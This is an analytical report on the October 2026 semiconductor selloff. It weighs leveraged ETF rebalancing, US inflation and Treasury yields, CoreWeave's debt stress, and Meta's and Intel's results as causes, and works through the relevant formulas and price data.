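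Foreign investors sold 3.6 trillion won more of Kospi shares than they bought. Korean institutions and individuals were net buyers.

Reports differed on the role of CXMT. *코스피·코스닥 7% 폭락 마감⋯증시 동반 '패닉'* (윤, 2026) listed Chinese competition in memory first, followed by fears of higher US interest rates and doubts about the profitability of AI investment. *Chip Stock Selloff Deepens in Asia, Extends to Europe and US* (McKeever, 2026) linked the Korean memory makers' losses since the start of the week to CXMT, but linked the latest selling to US inflation and AI companies' debts. Lee and Xinhua emphasized inflation and AI spending.

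McKeever's division fits the timing best. The Kospi's 5.46% fall on Tuesday the 13th came before the inflation figures, and The Bull attributed it to CXMT. The larger fall on the 15th came hours after SOX dropped 4.3% in New York in response to those figures, and CXMT had made no new announcement.

Companies outside the memory business fell too. Hyundai Motor lost 5.74% on the 15th, and the battery maker LG Energy Solution lost 4.62%. In Tokyo, the technology investor SoftBank was down nearly 10% during the day, while the flash memory maker Kioxia was down 11%, according to 金融界.

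### Did leveraged funds make it worse?

A leveraged fund aims to return a fixed multiple of a stock's move each day. If SK Hynix falls 3%, a twofold SK Hynix fund should fall 6%. To maintain that multiple, the fund has to buy after the stock rises and sell after it falls, whatever its manager thinks of the company.

The size of the trade can be calculated from a fund's assets A, its multiple L and the stock's daily return r. Before the stock moves, the fund has an exposure of L × A to it.

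- The exposure becomes L × A × (1 + r).
- The assets become A × (1 + L × r).
- For the next day, the fund needs an exposure of L × A × (1 + L × r).

The fund has to trade the difference between the last amount and the first, which simplifies to:

L(L − 1) × r × A

A fund that aims for twice a stock's daily return and has $10 billion in assets starts the day with $20 billion of exposure. If the stock falls 11%, the fund loses $2.2 billion, leaving it with $7.8 billion in assets and $17.8 billion of exposure. To bring its exposure back to twice its assets, or $15.6 billion, it has to sell $2.2 billion. It often does this by reducing its contracts with banks, which then sell shares they held to hedge those contracts.

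Funds that bet against a stock push its price in the same direction as funds that bet on it. After a fall, a fund with a multiple of −2 has to increase its bet by three times as much per dollar of assets as a fund with a multiple of 2 sells, because L(L − 1) is 6 for the first and 2 for the second.

Such funds had become very large in Korean memory stocks. *Hong Kong retail investors reel as SK hynix ETF swings turn painful* (Ao, 2026) reports that one twofold SK Hynix fund in Hong Kong, run by the asset manager CSOP, held $13 billion in June and $8.8 billion on 9 July. The bank Goldman Sachs estimated that all leveraged funds on Korean stocks held about $40 billion in June. It also estimated that a 5% market move could force $4.7 billion of trades, and that trades connected to SK Hynix could exceed 20% of the stock's average daily volume. For a 5% move, the formula gives $4 billion of trades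 by $40 billion of twofold funds, so Goldman's figure is plausible, especially if some of the money was in funds that bet against stocks.

South Korea first allowed single-stock leveraged ETFs in 2026. On 22 June, the head of its Financial Supervisory Service said he should have stopped them and blamed them for that month's market swings, according to TechNews 科技新報's *個股型槓桿 ETF 引爆韓股海嘯，台灣人瘋「正二」該警惕什麼* (2026). From 31 July, investors needed a cash deposit of 30 million won to trade them.

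It is harder to establish how much these funds sold on 15 October, because the available figures for their assets are from the summer. Assets in the Korean funds tied to Samsung and SK Hynix had fallen from a peak of 17.6 trillion won to 9.92 trillion by late July, according to ANI's *Leveraged chip ETFs under scrutiny in Korea* (2026). If the funds still held that much in mid-October, a 10% fall in the shares would have forced them to sell about 2 trillion won of exposure, more than half of foreign investors' net sales that day.

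New money offset a little of it. *'급등락' 레버리지 ETF, 개미 널뛰기⋯변동성 규제 안갯속* (윤, 2026) reports that individuals bought a net 93 billion won of these funds on the 15th. With twofold leverage, that would support about 186 billion won of purchases. Brokers' forced sales of shares that customers had bought but not paid for were also fairly small, at 80.5 billion won.

Prices during the day are a better test than these estimates. Hong Hao, the chief investment officer of Lotus Asset Management, told Ao that leveraged funds have to adjust at or near the market's close. If their selling had driven the crash, prices should have dropped most steeply late in the day. But the Kospi opened 5.59% lower, so nearly three quarters of the day's loss had already happened at the open. It was down 8.02% around the time of the halt and 7.57% at the close. SK Hynix and Samsung also finished slightly above their midday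 prices. This suggests that the funds were not the main cause, though they may have contributed indirectly if traders who expected forced selling sold early.

SK Hynix's price in the following days is also evidence against forced selling as the cause. When forced selling pushes a share below what investors think it is worth, buyers usually bring the price back up fairly soon. SK Hynix closed at 1,263,000 won on 23 October, just 1,000 won above its close on the 15th. It recovered only in the last week of the month, when it rose 10.89% in a day during a rally over chipmakers' earnings.

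Lee Hyo-seob of the Korea Capital Market Institute said in July that the funds "do not create volatility from scratch" but magnify it. The October evidence is consistent with that, but how much they magnified it is uncertain.

The case that leveraged ETFs contributed to the fall is weaker for US chip stocks. *US asset managers retreat from Korea-linked leveraged ETFs* (Lee, 2026) reports that two American funds on SK Hynix's US-listed shares, one betting on a rise and the other on a fall, together held just over $2 million on 23 October and were about to close. Their trades could hardly have moved share prices.

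Leveraged funds on American chip stocks could matter more. A triple-leveraged fund with $10 billion in assets would have to sell about $2.3 billion after a 3.8% fall like the one on 16 October. That is only an illustration, because this report does not have the funds' actual assets in October. On 15 October, the only day with both a morning and a closing figure, SOX recovered most of its early 3.6% loss and finished down about 1% or less, which does not look like a wave of forced selling at the close.

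## Did interest rates and AI borrowing cause the fall?

SOX fell 4.3% on 14 October, the day the US government reported higher inflation than economists had expected, and many commentators blamed the prospect of higher interest rates. Ehsan attributed the whole losing streak to oil, interest rates and doubts about AI spending. The bond market supports only part of this, because long-term interest rates peaked just before chip stocks did and then fell along with them. Worry about AI companies' debts fits the timing better, at least from 14 to 16 October. The 6.7% fall on 22 October looks more like a reaction to doubts about whether AI spending would pay off.

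Higher interest rates can lower chip stocks in two ways. When safe bonds pay more, investors pay less for profits that are years away. This effect, called discounting, can lower a chipmaker's share price even if the company sells every chip it planned to sell. Higher rates also make borrowing more expensive, so companies that borrow to buy AI chips may buy fewer of them.

### Inflation, oil and the Fed

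The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raises short-term interest rates to slow inflation. In September 2026 it raised them by a quarter of a percentage point, to a target range of 3.75% to 4%. This was its first increase since 2023.

Investors had reason to expect more rate increases, partly because of oil prices. War in Iran was disrupting energy supplies from the Middle East. West Texas crude, the American benchmark, reached $101.91 a barrel on 14 October. Brent, the international benchmark, traded at $112.33 on 22 October, after Houthi attacks in Saudi Arabia added to concern about supply, according to EconoTimes.

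The inflation figures published on 14 October showed that consumer prices had risen 3.7% in the year to September, compared with the 3.6% economists had forecast (Xinhua, *U.S. inflation accelerates to 3.7 pct in September as gasoline prices surge*, 2026). Gasoline prices rose 9.1% in one month and accounted for more than half of that month's increase in consumer prices. Inflation excluding food and energy was 2.6%. Tiffany Wilding, an economist at the bond manager PIMCO, was particularly concerned about housing costs, which have little to do with the war.

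The surprise was small, at a tenth of a percentage point, but it mattered because the Fed was due to meet two weeks later and investors now thought another rate increase was more likely.

On 28 October the Fed voted 10 to 2 to leave rates unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Holds Rates at 3.75% to 4% as Warsh Seeks More Evidence* (2026). Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack dissented because they wanted a quarter-point increase. Officials had signaled that they might well raise rates again by the end of the year, according to Irwin's *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* (2026). In commentary published on 22 October, the exchange company CME Group had put the chance of a December increase at 67%, based on futures prices.

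The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, said that credit had tightened for some businesses since September and that investors were becoming "somewhat more discerning in their capital allocations", which he seemed to welcome (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). He also said that capital spending was a historically high share of the economy and that high-tech investment was leading its acceleration. Data centers may therefore be one reason the economy looked strong enough to bear higher rates. If so, the AI boom was helping to raise its own borrowing costs.

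### How much can discounting explain?

An investor who can earn 5% on a government bond will want a higher return from a risky share. Call that required return r. If a company's earnings grow at a rate g every year, forever, and shareholders receive all of them, the shares are worth:

value = next year's earnings / (r − g)

The forward multiple is then 1 / (r − g). With r at 9% and g at 4%, it is 1 / 0.05, or 20. If r rises to 9.5%, the multiple drops to 1 / 0.055, or about 18.2, so the share price falls by about 9% even though earnings forecasts haven't changed.

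Shares in fast-growing companies are more sensitive to r, because more of their value comes from distant years. With g at 6%, the same half-point rise in r cuts the multiple from 33.3 to 28.6, a fall of 14%. No chipmaker grows at a constant rate forever, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

For discounting alone to cause SOX's 15.7% loss, starting from a multiple of 20, r would have had to rise from 9% to about 9.9% in eight sessions. Long-term interest rates fell instead. The usual measure is the yield on ten-year US government (Treasury) bonds, which is the annual return to a buyer at the current price. It touched 5.344% on 1 October, its highest since 2002, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Steady as Buyers Resurface* (2026). It was 5.31% on 5 October, the day before SOX's peak for the month, and 5.09% on 16 October, the last day of the streak,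 according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Yield Fell 22 Basis Points to 5.09%* (2026). If r had fallen by the same 0.22 percentage points, chip stocks should have gained almost 5% under the formula.

The daily figures show the same pattern. In the table, the yields for 8 October come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Pulls Back to 5.22% After a Relentless Climb* (2026), those for 14 and 15 October from EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury’s 10-Year and 30-Year Yields Fall 9 Basis Points* (2026), and those for later dates from other EconoTimes reports.

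| Date | SOX | 10-year yield | Change in yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 8 October | fell | 5.22% | −0.06 |
| Wed 14 October | −4.3% | 5.19% | slightly down |
| Thu 15 October | about −1% or less | 5.10% | −0.09 |
| Fri 16 October | −3.8% | 5.09% | −0.01 |
| Mon 19 October | +1.61% | 5.15% | +0.06 |
| Thu 22 October | −6.7% | 4.96% | −0.17 |

On each of these six days, chip stocks and yields moved in the same direction. If discounting had been driving the stocks, they should have risen when yields fell. Friday 9 October fits the rates explanation better, since SOX fell and the yield appears to have risen slightly.

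The fall on 14 October, the day of the inflation report, is the hardest to explain by discounting. SOX lost 4.3% that day. Yields rose just after the release, as Xinhua reported, but Morningstar's *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.086%* (2026) shows that day as the second of three consecutive daily declines, so by mid-afternoon the yield was below its level of the day before.

Investors may have reacted late to higher yields, but that reaction would have had to begin just as yields were easing. SOX gained 4.7% in the first four sessions of October, when yields were near their peak. The ten-year yield had climbed from 4.05% on 2 March, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Par Yield Remains 110 Basis Points Above March* (2026), and adding the whole rise to the discount rate r would cut a multiple of 20 to 16. Chip stocks had still risen steeply in 2026, presumably because growth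 in expected profits outweighed the higher discount rate. High rates may have started to lower prices once investors began to doubt those profits.

Short-term rates may have mattered more. Investors expected the Fed to raise them, and the two-year yield is a better guide to those expectations than the ten-year yield. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Treasury Yields Slide After Economic Data, 10-Year Hits 4.927%* (2026) put the two-year yield at 4.586% on the morning of 30 October and took that day's drop as a sign that traders were leaning toward a rate cut in December. This seems wrong, because a two-year yield more than half a point above the top of the Fed's range suggests that traders still expected increases, but fewer than before. Expected increases raise the cost of borrowing, but they should matter less for the value of profits ten years away, which depends mainly on long-term rates.

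The fall in chip stocks may have lowered Treasury yields, rather than the other way around. Frightened investors often sell shares and buy Treasury bonds, which raises bond prices and lowers yields. That would explain why stocks and yields fell together.

The formula can produce a fall of 15.7% even if Treasury yields don't rise. The required return r includes a risk premium, which rises when investors become more nervous, and a large enough increase would account for the fall. A drop in expected growth from 4% to about 3.1% would also be enough. Neither change would be an effect of interest rates, and share prices alone can't show which happened.

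Higher rates should also hurt companies outside the chip industry. But the Dow rose slightly in the week that SOX lost more than 11%, from about 51,740 on 9 October to about 52,000 a week later, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s closing figures. This is limited evidence against rates as the cause, since the Dow holds many slower-growing companies that discounting affects less. Small companies, which tend to depend more on borrowing, did worse. The Russell 2000, an index of their shares, lost about 3% that week, so some worry about credit may have spread beyond technology.

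### CoreWeave's week

Worries about debt most visibly hurt CoreWeave, the leading "neocloud". Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that rent out computing power from Nvidia processors and often borrow to buy the processors. CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% on 14 October and 11.9% on 16 October.

CoreWeave's shares were down another 6% before the market opened on Thursday 15 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026), but closed 5.9% higher, according to KSL's *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses*. Both articles are Reuters reports. At Thursday's close the shares were still down more than 15% for the week, and Friday's fall brought the loss to about 25%. The figures also imply that CoreWeave lost around 5% on Monday and Tuesday, before the inflation report.

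CoreWeave's bonds fell as well. When a bond's price drops, its yield rises, because a new buyer pays less for the same future payments. The yield on a CoreWeave bond due in 2031 briefly passed 16% on 15 October, and the bond was heading for its fifth weekly loss in a row. By 19 October the yield had eased to 15.13%, according to EconoTimes.

CoreWeave fixed the interest payments on that bond when it sold it in April, so it isn't paying 16%. The 16% yield is a guide to what lenders would charge the company for similar new debt. Traders commonly call a bond distressed when it yields ten percentage points more than Treasury bonds, and CoreWeave's yielded about eleven more.

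Treasury yields were falling that week, so CoreWeave's yield rose entirely because lenders demanded a larger premium over Treasuries to lend to the company. Fear of what the Fed would do next may still have made lenders more cautious.

The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default also rose, to about 1,000 basis points, or 10% of the insured debt, a year. BNN Bloomberg reported that this price implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier.

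The calculation behind such a figure is fairly simple. If insurance costs a share s of the debt each year, and lenders would recover a share R of their money after a default, the implied chance of default within five years is roughly:

1 − e^(−5s / (1 − R))

With s at 10% and R at 50%, this gives 63%. With R at 40%, another common assumption, it gives 57%. Both figures are probably higher than the odds traders believed, because sellers of insurance charge more than the loss they expect, especially when many people want protection at once. Even so, traders clearly saw default as a serious possibility.

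### Why lenders worried

Reuters puts CoreWeave's debt at around $50 billion. The company's filing for 30 June listed $35.1 billion of debt and $16.5 billion of lease liabilities, which are commitments to pay rent on assets such as buildings and equipment. Together these total $51.6 billion, so Reuters' figure may well include leases.

CoreWeave was also spending far more than it earned. Analysts expected revenue of nearly $13 billion in 2026 and a loss of $2.13 billion. The company planned capital spending of $35 billion to $39 billion, having raised the forecast by $4 billion in August. Even if it had no running costs and put all its revenue into capital spending, it would still need about $24 billion from other sources to reach the middle of that range. Each extra percentage point of interest on $24 billion costs $240 million a year, or about 11% of the expected loss.

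The chips bought with this debt also lose value quickly. Suppose a company borrows $100 to buy chips and repays $20 a year. After two years it still owes $60. If a newer generation has cut the old chips' resale value to $40 by then, a lender that seizes and sells them loses a third of what it is owed. The company would also need to buy new chips to keep its customers.

CoreWeave's chief executive responded to these worries by pointing to its large backlog of signed deals. A backlog helps because lenders care more about contracted payments than resale values. But CoreWeave still has to build the data centers before customers pay to use them, and those customers must still be able to pay.

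Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and also sells it processors. If CoreWeave could no longer borrow, Nvidia could lose sales and also lose money on its investment. Investors tend to dislike such arrangements because some of the demand for the supplier's products may depend on the supplier's own money.

### Could CoreWeave's troubles lower all chip stocks?

CoreWeave is too small to account directly for much of the fall. Reuters reported that the US technology giants were expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. CoreWeave's planned spending was equal to about 5% of that, and some of it pays for buildings and power equipment instead of chips. If CoreWeave stopped buying chips, sales would fall by a few percent at most, unless other buyers cut back too. Processors were in short supply, so other customers might also buy the ones CoreWeave didn't.

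CoreWeave is also unusual among technology companies. Analysts at BCA Research, an investment research firm, blamed the inflation report for the sell-off in CoreWeave's shares and called the company "a highly indebted play on future data center demand". They said other technology companies are, on average, considerably less sensitive to interest rates.

The hyperscalers pay for much of their spending out of profits, so higher interest rates are a smaller problem for them. If they borrowed $200 billion and rates were half a percentage point higher, they would owe an extra $1 billion a year in interest, which is unlikely to make them cancel a data center when they are spending $700 billion. Cash is a bigger constraint than interest rates. Reuters reported that the build-out was straining cash flow even at Alphabet, Google's parent company. A company that has used up its spare cash has to borrow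 more, and its lenders and shareholders then have more say over how much it spends.

Some investors were already uneasy about this. Dan Coatsworth of the investment platform AJ Bell told McKeever of "a growing fear that big names in the tech space are running too fast". He was giving his opinion of other people's motives, so share prices are a useful check on it.

Share prices give some support to this explanation. On 14 October CoreWeave fell 15.5% and SOX fell 4.3%. The next day CoreWeave turned an early loss into a gain, while SOX recovered most of its early loss. Both fell sharply again on 16 October. Investors in both seem to have been responding to the same worry that week, though three days is a short record.

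Nvidia's share price fits the credit explanation less well. A shortage of credit for neoclouds should hurt Nvidia more than most chip companies, because neoclouds mainly rent out Nvidia's processors. But on 16 October Nvidia fell only 1.43%, while AMD, Intel and Micron fell nearly 6%. Investors may have expected Nvidia to find other buyers, or they may have been worried about something broader than CoreWeave.

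Fear about AI debt may well explain much of the loss from 14 to 16 October, but it probably doesn't explain how the streak began. CoreWeave's bond began its run of weekly losses in mid-September, yet SOXX gained 11% that month. If the bond's fall was a warning, chip investors ignored it for about three weeks. SOX had also lost about 5% by 9 October, before the inflation report and CoreWeave's steepest falls.

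### Raedler's warning about capital cycles

Some analysts worried more about the amount of spending than about the cost of debt. Sebastian Raedler of Bank of America said the average forecast for hyperscalers' capital spending had tripled, from $330 billion in early 2025 to $1 trillion, as Ehsan reported. This is higher than Reuters' $700 billion, probably because the two figures cover different years or groups of companies. Raedler warned that most big investment booms in history had ended badly, although the technology behind them often worked as well as people had hoped.

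A new technology can succeed even if many of its investors lose money. When a technology is promising, many companies build capacity for it at once, without knowing how much the others will build. They can end up with too much capacity, which lowers prices. That is good for users but bad for the investors who paid for it. This happened with the fiber-optic cable that telecom companies laid in the late 1990s. Internet traffic did grow enormously, but several of those companies went bankrupt first.

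Chipmakers are at risk as soon as hyperscalers' spending levels off, even if no company goes bankrupt. If spending stayed at $1 trillion, investors who had paid for years of further growth would lose money even though chip sales were still at a record for the year.

Raedler's comparison, however, allows for exceptions and cannot be used to predict when a cycle will turn. AI companies also have far more customers than most young industries did, and the hyperscalers' older businesses make enough profit to absorb some bad investments. The forecasts may also have tripled for good reason, if demand for computing power kept exceeding companies' plans.

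Like high interest rates, the warning is a weak explanation for why chip stocks fell in October, because it applied just as well in September, when they were rising. It helps to explain why they had so far to fall once investors became nervous. Ehsan considered equipment makers the most exposed to a slowdown in spending, but on 16 October they fell slightly less than AMD, Intel and Micron.

### What happened on 22 October?

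The 6.7% fall on Thursday 22 October is the clearest test of these explanations. Higher discount rates can't explain it, because the ten-year yield dropped that day from 5.13% to 4.96%, an unusually large one-day move. In the formula, lowering r from 9% to 8.83% raises the multiple from 20 to 20.7, so chip stocks should have gained about 3.5%.

Oil doesn't explain the drop in yields well either. Brent was up 3.2% that afternoon, which would normally raise fears of inflation and push yields up. Bond investors may have been buying safe assets because technology stocks were falling, which would make the drop in yields partly a result of the sell-off.

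The losses were also narrow. The Dow rose slightly, and more US stocks gained than lost. A general fear of higher rates or a weaker economy would probably have hurt more companies.

The main news about AI spending was Meta's third-quarter report, published the day before. Revenue rose 26% from a year earlier to $64.60 billion, and capital spending was $34.91 billion, according to EconoTimes. Meta's spending on long-lived assets therefore equaled 54% of its revenue. Meta said that AI was already helping its advertising business, but that its AI investments would take longer to pay off than its core business did.

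Meta also raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion and left the top at $145 billion. This looks like good news for chip companies, though the midpoint rose by only $2.5 billion, or less than 2%.

Investors may have sold chip stocks anyway because a share price depends mostly on the years after 2026. More spending now reduces Meta's free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and capital spending. If the returns come slowly, Meta's shareholders may press it to spend less in 2027 or 2028. The same announcement can therefore raise expected chip sales for this year and lower them for later years. Investors who had hoped for a larger increase may also have been disappointed that the top of the range was unchanged.

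Angelo Kourkafas, a strategist at the investment firm Edward Jones, gave a similar explanation in a note that the Associated Press quoted. He wrote that investors were weighing the cost of AI infrastructure against uncertainty about when it would earn a return. His explanation fits the price moves better than interest rates or oil do, because technology stocks fell while most others rose.

It is still an inference from one day's events. The chipmaker Texas Instruments and the carmaker Tesla had also scheduled their results for the 21st. A slightly higher spending forecast from one customer is also an odd reason for the whole chip industry to lose 6.7% of its value. Investors were probably nervous already, after losing 15.7% in eight sessions and recovering only a little of it.

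The Fed's decision on the 28th removed the immediate threat of another rate increase, and Treasury yields fell again on the morning of Friday 30 October, with the ten-year yield at 4.927%. SOX was down more than 7% by late that morning, after Intel's results.

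## Why did AMD and Intel fall further than Nvidia?

On 16 October, the last day of SOX's losing streak, AMD and Intel each fell nearly 6%, while Nvidia fell only 1.43%. Memory, networking and equipment companies lost nearly as much as AMD and Intel, so Nvidia's small fall is what needs explaining. Its shares had risen much less than the others earlier in the year, and they were probably cheaper relative to expected profits. Intel's 29% crash two weeks later had separate causes, mainly a weak market for personal computers.

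The table compares 16 October with the morning of 30 October, the day after Intel's results. The 16 October figures are from Ehsan, and the 30 October prices are those EconoTimes reported at 11:37 a.m.

| Company | 16 October | 30 October, 11:37 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | −5.95% | −9.64% |
| Intel | −5.79% | −28.33% |
| Micron | −5.63% | −5.01% |
| KLA | −5.00% | |
| Lam Research | −4.87% | −6.50% |
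| Applied Materials | −4.82% | −7.04% |
| Broadcom | −4.52% | −5.36% |
| Nvidia | −1.43% | −3.56% |
| SOX | −3.8% | more than −7% |

The gap was smaller over longer periods. AMD lost 19% over the eight sessions, about three percentage points more than SOX. SMH, which has a larger share of its holdings in Nvidia, lost about three percentage points less than SOXX over the whole month. Intel lost more on the last trading day of October than SOX did all month.

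### How much the shares had already gained

Intel's shares were up more than 150% for the year just before its results (Wheatley, 2026, *Intel shares plummet more than 20% following weak guidance*). By the end of May they had reached a high of $132.75, seven times their low of the previous twelve months, according to MarketBeat. Nvidia's shares were up only 10% for the year in mid-July.

A large gain can make a stock more vulnerable to a sell-off. More of its holders have a profit to take, and some bought only because the price was rising and will sell when it stops. Ehsan thought investors were unwinding popular positions of this kind.

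But the size of a stock's earlier gain doesn't predict the size of its fall very well. Micron had gained far more than Intel by mid-October, yet it fell slightly less on the 16th. A stock that has gained a lot also has no reason to fall if its expected profits have risen just as much. Past gains help explain why Nvidia fell less than the other stocks, but not why the others fell by different amounts.

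### Beta

Some stocks usually rise and fall more than the market, and beta measures how much more. It is the covariance of a stock's returns with an index's returns, divided by the variance of the index's returns. This equals the slope of the line that best fits the stock's returns plotted against the index's. If a stock has a beta of 1.5 against SOX and SOX falls 4%, the stock's expected fall is 6%, so only a loss beyond 6% needs an explanation specific to the company.

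AMD lost 19% over the eight sessions, 1.2 times as much as SOX. If AMD's beta against SOX was around 1.2, which would not be unusual, a loss of that size would be expected from the fall in the index. AMD also rose more than Nvidia on at least one day, gaining 3.65% on 3 November while Nvidia gained 2.29%, according to FinancialContent's *AMD (NASDAQ:AMD) surprises with Q3 sales, stock soars* (2026).

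Nvidia fell 0.4 times as much as SOX on 16 October and about half as much on the morning of the 30th. Those ratios are low, given that investors were mainly worried about AI spending and Nvidia earns most of its money from AI chips. But two days are far too few to estimate a beta, and Nvidia lost a quarter of its value in November, which suggests that its shares were not reliably stable.

Beta also measures how much a stock tends to move with its index but doesn't explain why. A stock may swing more than the index because the company's profits do, or because its price depends more on growth expected far in the future.

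### Valuations

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, said on 2 November that makers of central processors and chip equipment had recently suffered the most, after very strong growth earlier in the year. Nvidia and Broadcom had held up better than their peers, and Rasgon thought their lower valuations had probably helped, according to MarketWatch's *Chip stocks are suffering from a 'crisis of confidence'* (2026). Analog chipmakers, whose chips handle continuous signals such as voltage and temperature, had also done better than the sector. They depend less on AI because they sell mostly to carmakers and industrial companies.

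A rough calculation supports the idea that AMD and Intel were expensive. On 29 October, AMD closed at about $566 and Intel at about $92, calculated from the next day's prices in FinancialContent's *Why Intel (INTC) stock is trading lower today* (2026). Their adjusted third-quarter profits were $2.09 and $0.52 per share. Multiplying those profits by four puts AMD at 68 times earnings and Intel at 44. The fund that tracks SOX was at 27 times past earnings in mid-November, though share prices had dropped by then.

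These multiples are based on current profit. Forward multiples would be lower for AMD because analysts expected its profits to keep growing fast. Still, the price of a share with such a high multiple depends heavily on expected growth. In the constant-growth formula used above for interest rates, with a required return of 9%, cutting the growth forecast by half a percentage point lowers the share price by 9% if the multiple is 20 and by 20% if it is 50. The same doubt about AI spending could therefore lower AMD's share price much more than Nvidia's.

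Micron does not fit this explanation well. It looked cheap relative to expected earnings and still fell about as much as AMD on 16 October. Broadcom also fell more than SOX that day, despite its lower valuation, although it did better than SOX on the morning of 30 October. Investors apparently put little weight on a low multiple when they doubted the profit forecast behind it, and memory profits are particularly hard to forecast.

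### AI customers and personal computers

AMD earned 64% of its revenue from data centers in the third quarter, up from 47% a year earlier (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Its main hope for further growth is Helios, a system that fills a data center rack with AMD's AI processors. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta as customers (Wheatley, 2026, *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*). If one of these companies delayed a large order, AMD could miss its forecasts by a wide margin.

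Some of the money AMD puts into its customers also comes back to it as sales. AMD invested $1 billion in Meta's latest share offering and committed $5 billion to Anthropic. It has given some customers warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares at a set price. These deals raise the same doubt about demand as Nvidia's investment in CoreWeave.

This could explain part of the gap between AMD and Nvidia. Nvidia relies on many of the same customers, but it has an established business with them, while AMD is only starting to deliver Helios. This explanation can't account for Intel's fall on 16 October, because Intel sells few AI processors.

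Dependence on PCs doesn't explain that day's falls either. The division that sells Intel's PC chips brought in 49% of the company's third-quarter revenue, while PC chips brought in 22% of AMD's. If investors had been selling because of PCs, Intel should have fallen much further than AMD, but the two fell almost equally. So did Micron, even though it benefited from high memory prices. PCs became important to the share prices only when Intel published its outlook.

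### Why equipment makers are exposed

Chipmakers can quickly postpone a new factory when their own customers order less, which is why Ehsan considered equipment makers so exposed.

Suppose a chipmaker has 100 machines and replaces 10 of them each year. If demand for its chips grows 20%, it needs 20 more machines as well, so it orders 30. If growth slows to 10%, it needs only 10 more and orders 20. Equipment sales fall by a third even though chip sales are still growing. If chip sales stay level, the order drops to 10 machines.

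Equipment makers' shares can fall when investors merely suspect that growth will slow. On 29 October Intel said it would spend $20 billion on factories and equipment in 2026 and more in 2027, according to a Korean article based on a Reuters report (박, 2026, *인텔, 실적 선방에도 시간외 23% 급락…공장사고·PC 부진에 발목*). Applied Materials' shares were nevertheless down 7.04% the next morning. Intel also expected its cash flow to stay negative for the year, so investors may have doubted that it could afford the plan. Rasgon, however, expected several years of growth for equipment makers.

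### Intel's results of 29 October

Intel's third quarter was fairly good. Revenue rose 21% from a year earlier to $16.51 billion, about what analysts had expected, and adjusted profit was 52 cents per share, above the expected 40 cents. Data center and AI revenue rose 78% to $7.3 billion, the strongest data center growth in 15 years, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Demand for Intel's server chips had revived because AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, need central processors as well as AI processors.

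Intel's trouble was in its PC division, where revenue fell 5% to $8.1 billion. Analysts had expected $8.98 billion. Memory had become so expensive that PC makers were shipping fewer machines, so Intel and its competitors sold fewer processors. Research firms put the fall in worldwide PC shipments at 21% to 22.4%, according to EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026). Companies also had less money for new laptops. Investors had known about memory prices all year, but the damage "came a little sooner and deeper than we thought", Intel's John Pitzer said in MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026).

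The AI boom was helping Intel's server business but hurting its PC business, because data centers were buying Intel's server chips and also the memory that PCs needed. Rasgon saw the weakness in PCs as a result of strong AI demand rather than a sign that it was failing.

Intel's forecast for the fourth quarter was much worse than analysts had expected:

| | Analysts' estimate | Intel's forecast | Difference |
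|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.1 billion | $15 billion to $16 billion | −9% at the midpoint |
| Adjusted profit per share | $0.43 | $0.25 | −42% |

Intel's profit shortfall is so much larger because it owns its factories and has to pay for them whether or not they are busy. Intel has about 5.5 billion shares, so a shortfall of 18 cents per share is about $1 billion of profit, on a revenue shortfall of $1.6 billion. AMD and Nvidia pay TSMC for the chips they order, so more of their costs fall when sales fall.

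An explosion at Intel's factory in Kiryat Gat, Israel, also contributed. It killed two workers earlier in October, seriously injured a third, and stopped the factory for about two weeks. Intel estimated that this would cost it $300 million of revenue in the fourth quarter and about as much in the first quarter of 2027. It would also reduce the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, by about two percentage points. The accident accounts for roughly a fifth of the missing revenue and perhaps a third of the missing profit.

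The factory mainly makes data center chips, which Intel already couldn't produce fast enough. Intel also had too few customers for its PC chips.

### The fall on 30 October

Intel closed down 28.58%, its worst day since 1974, according to The Korea Daily's *Intel Stock Crash* (2026). The fall wiped out about $140 billion of market value. The US government, which had bought 10% of Intel a little over a year earlier, lost about $12 billion on paper, and Nvidia lost about $6 billion on its stake, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英特尔股价暴跌29%创数十年最差表现 美国政府持股价值蒸发120亿美元* (2026). Intel's shares were still up nearly 80% for the year.

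Intel's expected profit for the next quarter dropped 42%, while its share price fell only 29%. The shares therefore ended the day more expensive relative to that profit, so multiple compression doesn't explain the fall, at least over the short term. Investors presumably expected some of the damage to be temporary. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, expected the PC slowdown to last until at least the middle of 2027.

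Analysts also worried about competition. Jefferies thought it was good that the weak forecast came from PCs rather than data centers, but expected Intel to keep losing market share throughout 2027. Morgan Stanley didn't find Intel's shares attractive even after the crash, partly because it expected AMD, Nvidia, and the processors that Amazon and Google design for themselves to grow faster than Intel.

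Other companies that depend on PCs or phones fell with Intel. The PC maker Dell was down 13% before the market opened (Moadel, 2026, *Intel Plunges 25% as Weak Outlook and PC Slump Overshadow Earnings Beat*). Qualcomm, which sells processors for phones and some laptops, and Arm, which designs processors and collects a royalty on the chips that use them, had each lost about 11% by late morning. Expensive memory is bad for both companies because phones, like PCs, need it.

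AMD's fall looks too large to be explained by the news about PCs. A 20% drop in AMD's PC revenue would reduce its total revenue by a little over 4%, but its shares were down 12.28% at one point.

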